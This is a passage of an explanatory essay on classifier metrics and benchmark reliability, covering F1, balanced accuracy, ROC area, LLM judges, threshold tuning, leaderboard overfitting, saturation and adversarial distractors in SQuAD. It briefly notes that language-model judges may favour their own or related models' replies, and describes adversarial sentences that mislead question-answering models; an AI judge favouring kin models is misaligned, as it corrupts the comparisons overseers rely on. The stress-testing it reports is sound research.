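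Balanced accuracy also weights misses and false alarms unequally when the classes differ in size. With 5% positives, it counts one miss as heavily as 19 false alarms, and with one positive in a thousand, as heavily as 999. A user might agree with those weights, but they come from the make-up of the test set. Prevalence doesn't affect balanced accuracy in the way it affects F1. The classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on both test sets, while its kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.39 and its Matthews coefficient from 0.70 to 0.45.

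The choice of metric can decide who wins a competition. Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest in which 37 systems classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked them by average recall over the three classes, which is equivalent to balanced accuracy, and named two joint winners. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall ranged from 64% to 70% across the classes, while one winner's ranged from 51% to 88%. Opitz also read 42 papers by organisers of similar contests and found that about 74% gave no argument for their metric or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

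### Putting a price on errors

A user who knows how bad each kind of error is can use cost-weighted error, which weights each miss and each false alarm by how bad it is and adds up the results. Suppose a doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If each unnecessary biopsy counts as 1, the total is 550 for A, 957 for B and 328 for C. Sending all 1,000 patients for a biopsy would give a total of 700, so B is worse than having no classifier, even though it has the best accuracy, kappa and Matthews coefficient.

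Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking classifiers by accuracy assumes both kinds of error are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common metric for two-class problems at two of them. At the third, on health, researchers relied more on the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality.

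*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) tells a story about a factory that has to sort electronic components into long-lived and short-lived ones. It can use either of two classifiers, one 75% accurate and the other 62%. Most of the usual metrics favour the more accurate one, but when the manager tries both, the less accurate one earns more money. It mislabels 15% of all components as long-lived when they are short-lived, compared with 18% for the other classifier. Assuming only errors cost money, it would be cheaper whenever that mistake cost more than about five times as much as the opposite one.

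People often don't know the costs, however. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very hard to say how much worse one error is than the other, and that the problem is almost as bad in finance, where everything is measured in money. But a rough answer is often enough. For A, B and C, a doctor needs to decide only whether a miss is more or less than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. When the answer is less clear, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost over a range that experts consider plausible.

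### Scores that cover every threshold

All of these metrics describe a classifier at one threshold. If nobody has chosen a threshold yet, a researcher can plot the results at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives an area of 0.5.

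If A, B and C are one classifier at three thresholds, the area under straight lines through the three points is about 0.92. It measures how well the classifier's scores separate the two classes, but doesn't help the user choose among the three thresholds.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same way. Random guessing gives an area under this curve close to the share of positives in the test set, so the area, like F1, is hard to compare between test sets where that share differs.

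Christen and colleagues say that researchers should never use the area under the ROC curve to compare classifiers. It is equivalent to averaging the cost of errors over many possible cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. They liken this to measuring length with a stretchy ruler, and recommend the H-measure, which fixes the weights in advance. The criticism is sound for someone who wants to minimise costs. But the ROC area is also the chance that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, which means the same thing for every classifier. A hospital with a limited and changing number of intensive-care beds may want to know that chance, and Flores and colleagues match the ROC area to this type of problem.

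### Why no metric has every desirable property

Gösgens and colleagues asked whether one metric could have all the properties people would like. They proved that no metric for two-class problems can have these three at once:

- **Monotonicity:** correcting an error raises the score.
- **Constant baseline:** random labels get the same expected score however many of them are positive.
- **Distance:** the gap between a score and the perfect score behaves like a distance, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

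The proof needs only an example in which exactly one of n items, x, is positive. Let c be the perfect score and h the score for labelling x and one other item positive. Let s₁ be the score for labelling only one wrong item positive, and s₂ the score for labelling only two wrong items positive.

A random guess with one positive label is right with probability 1/n. A random guess with two positive labels includes x with probability 2/n. A constant baseline makes their expected scores equal, so

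c + (n − 1)s₁ = 2h + (n − 2)s₂.

Now let y be another item. The distance from {x} to {y} is c − s₁. The path through {x, y} has two steps of length c − h, so c − s₁ ≤ 2(c − h), which means 2h − c ≤ s₁. With the equation, this gives s₁ ≤ s₂. But two wrong labels are worse than one, so monotonicity requires s₁ > s₂, and the three properties contradict each other.

The theorem matters little when we rank classifiers, because hardly anyone needs the score to be a distance. Gösgens and colleagues show that the Matthews coefficient has all the other properties they consider in two-class problems. So does what they call symmetric balanced accuracy, which averages recall and precision over both classes. F1 has neither a constant baseline nor the distance property.

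They also tested how often metrics disagree in practice by comparing, over 12 days, six versions of a Yandex model that predicts rain up to two hours ahead. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked pairs of versions differently 96.5% of the time, while F1 and the Matthews coefficient did so only 3.4% of the time. The versions differed only in their thresholds, so in nearly every pair, one version missed less rain but raised more false alarms. Metrics that weigh those two errors differently were therefore almost certain to disagree. They would disagree less often about classifiers that also differed in quality.

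### Objections to the Matthews coefficient

Some researchers recommend the Matthews coefficient for all two-class problems. Opitz objects that it still depends on prevalence, and that with more than two classes an additional error can raise the score. The coefficient also favours classifiers that give most items the same label, because this makes the denominator of its formula smaller. The numerator ranks the three classifiers C, A, B, just as informedness does. But B labels only 207 of 1,000 items positive, so dividing by the denominator moves it from last place to first.

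The Matthews coefficient also ranks A oddly, below both B and C. A's counts are exactly what you would expect from using B on 6/17 of the items, chosen at random, and C on the rest. By the mixture axiom of Piérard and colleagues, A should therefore rank between B and C or tie with them. No fixed weights for misses and false alarms could put it below both.

### Choosing a language model as a judge

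Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. To compare two chatbots on safety, they might collect 1,000 replies from each, have the judge label each reply as a violation or not, and compare the two violation rates. They first choose a judge, usually by testing candidates on replies that people have already labelled.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the right metric for this choice. If a chatbot's true violation rate is x, the judge will report on average

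recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x).

The difference between two chatbots' reported rates equals the difference between their true rates multiplied by the judge's informedness, which is its recall minus its false-positive rate. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as informedness, so the top-ranked judge is the one that shrinks differences least.

In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 labelled replies are violations. One judge catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, and the other catches 47 and raises 69 false alarms. The second judge has a slightly higher F1, 0.47 compared with 0.45. But a true difference of ten percentage points in violation rates would appear as 6.1 points with the first judge and 4.9 with the second.

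They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked the chatbots 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation probably exaggerates balanced accuracy's advantage. It drew each judge's recall and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than guessing. Few developers would consider such judges, but F1 can give them high scores.

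The argument also leaves out sampling noise. With unlimited replies, any judge better than guessing would rank the chatbots correctly, so the size of the multiplier matters only because samples are limited. In another of the paper's examples, 200 of 1,000 replies are violations. One judge catches 50 and raises 20 false alarms, while a more cautious one catches 40 and raises none. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 against 0.60. Suppose each judge grades 1,000 replies from a chatbot with a 20% violation rate and 1,000 from one with a 30% rate. The first judge would report a larger gap on average, 2.25 percentage points against 2, but with a larger standard error, 1.2 points against 1.0. The cautious judge is therefore more likely to rank the chatbots correctly.

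The Matthews coefficient reflects this because it divides informedness by a measure of the spread in the judge's labels. It is 0.41 for the cautious judge and 0.35 for the other. Collot and colleagues reject correlation measures because they capture consistency between raters, but their simulation didn't include the Matthews coefficient. Their argument against F1 is much stronger than their argument that balanced accuracy is better than every alternative.

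As they acknowledge, the method also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every chatbot. But language models sometimes favour their own replies or those of related models. A judge that misses more of one chatbot's violations than another's could reverse their ranking even if its overall balanced accuracy is excellent, so developers would need to check its recall and specificity on each chatbot separately.

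## When does a higher score mean a better system?

A score can rise without the system getting better at its task, even when everyone agrees on the metric. The developer may have moved the threshold, chosen an averaging method that gives a higher score, or been lucky with the test items. They may also have tried so many versions that one fitted the test by chance.

### Tuning the threshold

Suppose a spam filter gives each email an estimated probability of being spam, and the estimates are calibrated, so that 40% of the emails with a score of 0.40 really are spam. A thousand emails fall into three groups:

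| Emails | Estimated probability of spam | Actual spam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 80 |
| 700 | 0.05 | 35 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the filter flags 100 emails and catches 90 of the 205 spam messages, for an F1 of 0.590. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.35, the filter flags 300 emails and catches 170 spam messages, and F1 rises to 0.673 even though the filter's estimates haven't changed. Accuracy falls from 0.875 to 0.835 because the filter now flags 130 genuine messages instead of 10.

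Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out which threshold gives the highest F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of items labelled positive plus the number that are really positive. Labelling one more item positive adds 1 to the denominator and, if the item has probability s of being positive, adds 2s to the numerator on average. That raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. The best threshold for calibrated scores is therefore half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. For the spam filter this threshold is 0.337, so maximizing F1 means flagging the emails scored 0.40 but not those scored 0.05.

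F1 can't exceed 1, so the best threshold is never above 0.5, and for a mediocre classifier it is well below. A researcher who tunes the threshold of a new method but leaves an older method at 0.5 can easily report an improvement that comes from the tuning. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an experiment on artificial data with few positives, in which tuning the threshold raised a classifier's F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%, the highest F1 possible on that data.

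The rule also makes an item's label depend on the other items in its batch, which is undesirable in uses such as medical diagnosis, where one patient's result would depend on other patients' scans. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. It gets a positive label if it is the item most likely to be positive in its batch. But in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the item would need a probability above 1/3 to get a positive label.

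### Averaging over classes

Many tasks have more than two classes, so researchers have to combine the results for all of them. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all the classes and applies the usual formula to the totals. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes.

Opitz points out in *From Bias and Prevalence to Macro F1, Kappa, and MCC* that micro F1 equals accuracy when every item has exactly one correct class and gets exactly one label. Calling a cat a dog is a false positive for "dog" and a false negative for "cat", so each mistake adds one to both totals. The formula then reduces to the share of correct labels, so reporting micro F1 alongside accuracy for such a task adds no information.

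Macro F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight, which is usually why people choose it, but it can reward odd behaviour. Lipton and colleagues studied software that tags medical articles using a set of 26,853 subject labels. When the software has no useful information about a rare label, the best strategy for macro F1 is to apply it to every article. A developer who tuned each label's threshold this way could end up with many obscure tags on each article, most of them wrong.

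There are also two formulas in use under the name macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz traces the second formula to a 2009 article.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show how far apart they can be. Take 10,200 items, of which 100 belong to class a and 10,100 to class b. A classifier labels all the a items correctly but also labels 10,000 of the b items as a:

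| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| Class b | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0196 |

For a classifier that is wrong 98% of the time, the average of the F1 scores is 0.0196, but the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall is 0.505.

Opitz and Burst prove that this second formula never gives the lower score and that the gap can approach 0.5. The two formulas can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. In one of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raises its score from 0.50 to 0.55 on the second formula but lowers it from 0.49 to 0.48 on the other. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to say which formula they used.

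### Averaging over folds

A similar problem comes up in cross-validation, which researchers use when they have too little data to set aside a large test set. They split the data into, say, four parts, or folds, train a classifier on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set. If the folds are the same size, averaging the four accuracy scores gives the same result as calculating accuracy once from all the predictions, but the two methods can give different F1 scores.

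Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give these results for a text classifier on 1,504 documents, of which 15 were positive:

| Fold | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| Total | 14 | 19 | 1 | | | |

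Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%, averaging precision and recall before combining them gives 73%, and computing F1 from the totals gives 58%. In another of their examples, the classifier labelled no items positive in one fold, so precision is undefined there because the formula divides by zero. F1 then ranges from 67% to 91%, depending on whether the software counts that fold as zero or skips it, and on how it averages.

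To compare the methods, Forman and Scholz ran a million simulations of classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Computing F1 from the totals was nearly unbiased, while the other methods were noticeably off when positives were rare. They also looked informally at dozens of published articles and found that most didn't say which method they had used. One popular software package used different methods in different parts of its interface. So when a paper reports an F1 a few points higher than an older paper's on a task with few positives, it is worth checking that both scores were computed the same way.

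### Luck with the test items

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For accuracy, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. A system that gets 85% of 1,000 items right has a standard error of 1.13 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, which is 2.2 points either way, or roughly 83% to 87%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items, and narrowing it to half a point either way would take about 20,000 items.

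Now suppose a new system gets 87% on the same 1,000 items. If the two scores came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 points, and we couldn't be confident that the new system was better. But both systems answered the same questions, so getting an easy or hard set of items mostly affects them equally. The comparison therefore depends on the items that only one system got right.

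Say the systems disagree on 60 items, 40 that only the new system got right and 20 that only the old one did. The standard error of the difference is then about √60/1,000, or 0.77 points, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The new system is probably better at this kind of item. If the systems had disagreed on 200 items, 110 to 90, the difference would still be two points, but the interval would include zero. A leaderboard that lists only total scores doesn't provide the information needed for this calculation, which is a good reason to publish each system's answer to each item. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers compare models statistically.

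The formula for accuracy doesn't apply to F1, because F1 isn't an average over items. As Forman and Scholz explain, how much one more true positive adds depends on how many false positives and false negatives there already are. Researchers can use the bootstrap instead. They draw 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 test items, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They compute F1 on this new set, repeat the process several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two systems, they compute both F1 scores on each set and look at the differences.

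For classifier A, with an F1 of 0.769 on 1,000 items, this would give an interval of about 3.6 points either way. Plugging 0.769 into the formula for accuracy would give 2.6 points, which is too narrow. The interval depends heavily on the number of positives. In the table of four folds, the combined F1 was 58%, but sampling error alone would make that figure uncertain by roughly 17 points either way, because only 15 of the 1,504 test documents were positive.

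### Using the same test again and again

These intervals don't hold when a developer tests many versions of a system and reports only the best score. If a hundred versions all had a true accuracy of 85%, and their errors on 1,000 items were independent, the highest score would be about 88%. Real versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from chance would be smaller, but it still wouldn't reflect a better system.

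An entrant can also raise a score deliberately, without improving the system, by submitting many sets of answers. In a contest with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a website that returns a score for each set of answers, someone could submit 200 random sets and keep the hundred or so that score above 50%. Each of these is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, so a majority vote among them on each question would score about 60%. The entrant would not have read any of the questions and would get about 50% on a new test. Contest organisers try to prevent this by limiting how often people can submit and by rounding the scores they return.

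Information about test items can leak into the design of new systems across a whole field without anyone cheating, because thousands of researchers read the same leaderboard, copy whatever scored well and adjust it. The evidence from image recognition is that this leakage didn't ruin the test sets, or at least not in the way one would expect from the textbook view that a test set used for ten years should be nearly worthless.

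### Why rankings last longer than scores

When systems are scored on the same test under fixed rules, many of the test's faults affect all of them. If the photographs are too easy, every score is too high, and if 5% of the labels are wrong, every system loses points. The test may then be a poor guide to how often a system will be right elsewhere, but it can still show which of two methods does better on that kind of item.

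Comparing scores on the same benchmark can be enough to settle arguments about which method works better. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, DARPA's first speech recognition benchmark showed that the most advanced AI of the time could not outperform "dumb" statistical methods. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, and deep learning took over the field.

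Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist in the Quanta interview, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on his book about the subject, he accepts the critics' argument that static tests narrow research, invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what systems can do. Machine learning researchers also put their test sets on the internet instead of locking them away, as statisticians would have done. Yet the field advanced mainly by competing on benchmarks. Hardt argues that if this progress is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked.

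That argument doesn't prove much by itself, because computers also got faster and datasets larger, and there is no similar field without benchmarks to compare with. Hardt concedes that he is making the observation in hindsight. The better evidence is that systems keep their rankings from one dataset to another even when their scores change.

The best-known example is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on it. Koyejo writes in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but that the order of the classifiers hardly changed. If years of competition had fitted the systems to the old photographs, the most heavily tuned ones should have lost the most accuracy and dropped in the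 ranking.

The size of the fall also depended on how the researchers chose the new photographs. They made several versions of the new test. For one, they used a different rule to select the images and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the system's top five guesses. The leading eleven systems each lost less than a percentage point on this version, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. The top two swapped places, but this isn't meaningful because they had been tied at 96.2% on the old test.

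Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss two later alternatives to ImageNet, LAIONet and ImageNot. On both, scores again dropped sharply but rankings stayed stable. ImageNot is the more severe test because its makers used noisy images from the web and tried to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and according to Hardt, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because the trained systems were new, this result is evidence about methods, and it suggests that the methods that did best on ImageNet were generally better ways to learn from images.

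A higher score is weaker evidence of a better system near the top of a benchmark. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes relabeling the ImageNet test photographs, many of which had a wrong label or showed several objects. Accuracy on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well for the weaker half of the classifiers, but less well for the stronger half. Several classifiers agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did, so by that standard they were more reliable than the old labels. When a system's remaining "errors" are often mistakes in the labels, a higher score may just mean that the system has learned to reproduce those mistakes.

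Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass that doubles as a bad thermometer, because it can show which system is better even when the scores are inaccurate. That is mostly what a research team needs when choosing between two designs, but a hospital or a regulator needs to know how often the system will be wrong. The ImageNet results are discouraging on that point, since scores changed by more than ten points on a careful copy of the same test.

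The difference also affects how to build a test. Suppose the organisers can pay for 10,000 labels from people who sometimes make mistakes. They could label 2,000 items five times each and take the majority label, or label 10,000 items once each. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of research by Hardt's group, reports that one label per item is best for benchmarking. The labels will be less accurate, but the errors affect every entrant equally, and the larger number of items makes it easier to tell the entrants apart.

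### Rankings of language models

Hardt doesn't expect the rankings of language models to be as dependable. The ImageNet entrants all learned from the same training images, but language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test. Hardt compares this with a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a better one who didn't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, describes an extreme case in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026): "benchmaxxing", where developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the abilities those scores are meant to reflect.

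Hardt's remedy is to train every model further on the same task material before comparing them. This would show which model has more potential, which is what a researcher wants to know. Someone who just wants to use a model without further training may be happy with the one that had already been trained on such material, provided that the test resembles their work.

Another difficulty is that people now rank language models on many tasks at once, and if they rank by average place, adding weak models can change the winner. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks out of three. X's places are 1, 1 and 2, and Y's are 2, 2 and 1, so X wins. Then two weak models enter, which come last on the two tasks X won but place between Y and X on the third. X's places become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while Y's average is still 1.67, so Y now wins even though neither X nor Y has changed. Hardt reports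 that adding weak models can reorder the leaders of popular benchmarks in this way, and that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to changes that ought to be irrelevant. Averaging scores instead of places would avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on how the scores for different tasks are put on a common scale.

### Sudden leaps

The shape of a metric can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a language model has to write out a ten-digit answer, and each digit has the same independent chance of being right. Exact match gives credit only if all ten are right, so the expected score is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power:

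| Chance that a digit is right | Expected exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 80% seems to have learned almost nothing, while one that goes from 90% to 99% seems to have made a breakthrough. Small tests exaggerate this effect. On a test of 200 problems, a model with an expected score of 0.1% has about an 82% chance of getting none right, so it would probably appear to have no ability.

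Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in a 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look abrupt. Other researchers had reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of the models' arithmetic answers by the number of changes needed to correct them, and the abrupt jumps became gradual improvement.

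The argument explains many leaps but probably not all. In a 2024 paper, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point, even under smoother metrics. A leap can also matter in practice even if the choice of metric produced it. An accountant has no use for a ten-digit total with one wrong digit, so the move from 35% to 90% makes a system much more useful for accounting. But the exact-match curve gives little warning of a leap, so when forecasting, it helps to track the score for single digits as well.

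### When the leaders are too close to call

If systems keep improving, a benchmark eventually becomes saturated, meaning it can no longer separate them. In the best case, this happens because researchers have solved the task, as with the handwritten digits of MNIST. The top systems can also have similar scores because the test is too short to detect the differences between them, or because the answer key is wrong on the items they still miss.

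Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is among 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each one they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divided it by the standard error of the difference. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index as

S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated by the study's cut-off of 0.7.

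That figure depends a good deal on an unusual choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of test items with its square root, so a test with 1,000 items counts as having about 32. If the best system scores 87% on a benchmark of that size and the fifth-best scores 82%, the ordinary standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the gap is very clear and the index would be close to 0. With the square root, the standard error is 9 points and the index is 0.74, so the benchmark counts as saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category, with most moving to a neighbouring one. Using the full number can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is best read as an upper estimate of how many benchmarks can no longer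 separate the leaders.

The index also doesn't distinguish a solved task from a stalled one. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if scores are near its ceiling, but they estimate the ceiling by the best score so far. A benchmark on which five systems are all stuck at 30% would therefore count as saturated too, and a new kind of model could make it useful again.

They then looked for features associated with saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but when they analysed all the features together, age and the number of test items were the two most consistent predictors. Longer tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller for longer tests. Making tests longer is still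 a good idea.

Benchmarks built by experts were more likely to still distinguish the leading systems than others of a similar age. Two examples are ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult language tasks. Experts may have helped by writing harder questions, but the two groups of benchmarks were not exactly the same age, so it is difficult to say how much the experts contributed. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no visible difference.

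Keeping the test data secret did not make benchmarks last longer either, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The evidence for this is weak, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the saturation rate, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and no statistical test could detect that difference. The way saturation works is a better reason not to rely on secrecy. A hidden test helps make a high score believable because it can stop models from memorising the answers, but if the models really do get better at the task, their scores will still bunch at the top.

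Benchmarks can quickly stop being useful. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Many of the problems that models kept failing had faulty checks that rejected working fixes. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test and keep adding new items, for instance by having people search for questions that the best current models get wrong. But Hardt's group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of collecting such questions and training on them.

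## Can a system score well without the ability the test is named for?

A benchmark usually takes its name from an ability, such as reading comprehension, but the score measures only how well the answers match the key. Test items can contain shortcuts, which are features that let a system without the ability find the right answer. To find out whether systems rely on a shortcut, researchers usually alter the items so that it stops working, then see whether scores fall. They did this most thoroughly with language tests from the late 2010s, so much of the best evidence concerns systems that are now obsolete.

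### SQuAD and the human score

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, one of the best-known reading tests. It has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Online workers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the words that answered them. They were encouraged to phrase the questions in their own words and could not copy and paste from the paragraph. The main metric is the average word-overlap F1 between a system's answers and the workers' answers.

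A simple program that looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the question scored an F1 of 20%. A statistical model by Rajpurkar and colleagues reached 51.0%, and within months another team's neural network reached 70.3%. According to the AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, systems passed the human score of 91.22% in September 2018.

By then, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had introduced a harder version in *Know What You Don't Know*, adding more than 50,000 questions that workers had written to look answerable but that the paragraph doesn't answer. A system with an F1 of 86% on the original test got only 66% on the new one, because it tended to guess when the paragraph held no answer. After ten months, systems passed the human score on this version too.

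The human score depends on how it is measured. Rajpurkar and colleagues first put it at 86.8%, based on how well workers' answers agreed with each other, and the later official figure was about 91%. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, used another method and got 80.7%. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, answered the questions themselves after practising on 500 examples, and scored 95.1%. The best system in 2017 scored 84.7%, already above the lowest of these human scores, but even in 2020, at 95.38%, systems were barely above the highest.

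### One misleading sentence

A system could answer many SQuAD questions by matching keywords. If asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880, it could look for the name of a city near the words "Tesla" and "1880", without working out who moved where. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph to test whether systems were doing this.

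A program drafted the sentences. It first altered the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about which NBC division handles foreign television distribution. The program then chose a fake answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to state that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

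One test paragraph describes Peyton Manning playing in a Super Bowl at 39 and breaking the age record of John Elway, who had won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A leading system first answered "John Elway". After a sentence was added about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the system answered "Jeff Dean".

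Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions. For each question, they had up to five misleading sentences to add to the passage, and they used the one that lowered the system's score most. Average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When they added one of the sentences at random instead, it fell to 46.6%.

The mistakes also looked like the result of keyword matching. In the four systems Jia and Liang examined closely, when a misleading sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. Systems more often stayed correct when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. For one system, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

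### How later systems did

Scores on the altered paragraphs rose a great deal over the next few years. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) gives results for BERT, a language model that researchers adapted to many tasks by further training. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues trained 19 newer, mostly larger models and reported the best result.

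| | F1 on original paragraphs | F1 with one random misleading sentence | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen systems, 2017 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 28.8 |
| BERT (base size), 2020 | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Best model in Gupta and colleagues, 2023 | 93.8 | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| Online workers, 2017 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 3.4 |

The shortcut had therefore become much less of a problem by 2023, though the best model still lost more than twice as much as people did. A stronger distraction could still mislead a leading chatbot model. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 250 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding four fake paragraphs that supported a plausible wrong answer cut its F1 from 91.1% to 77.0%. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so this result doesn't show how easily fake paragraphs would mislead a model today.

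The improvement on altered paragraphs also suggests that systems were learning more than shortcuts as their SQuAD scores rose. Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 SQuAD systems on Jia and Liang's altered paragraphs and found that each extra point on the ordinary test came with about 1.5 extra points on the altered one. Two systems with similar SQuAD scores could differ a good deal on the altered test, but the system with the higher SQuAD score was usually harder to mislead.

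Miller and colleagues also wrote new tests by applying the original procedure to different texts. On new Wikipedia paragraphs, the systems' scores differed from their old ones by only about 1.5 points on average, so years of competition had not fitted the systems to the particular test questions. The systems' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. The researchers' own scores fell by at most 3.0 points.

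So the systems had learned something that worked on any Wikipedia paragraph but less well on other kinds of writing. Systems that scored higher on SQuAD lost less. An older system that scored 77.2% on SQuAD lost 21.0 points on the Amazon reviews, while one that scored 94.9% lost 9.2. Progress on SQuAD did carry over to other texts, but a SQuAD score of 95% was too high an estimate of how well a system would answer questions about product reviews.

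### Answering with half the question missing

Some tests contain shortcuts so strong that a system can do well without seeing the whole item. The task in natural language inference is to determine whether, given one sentence (the premise), a second sentence (the hypothesis) must be true, must be false, or could be either. Researchers valued the task because it seemed to require understanding both sentences.

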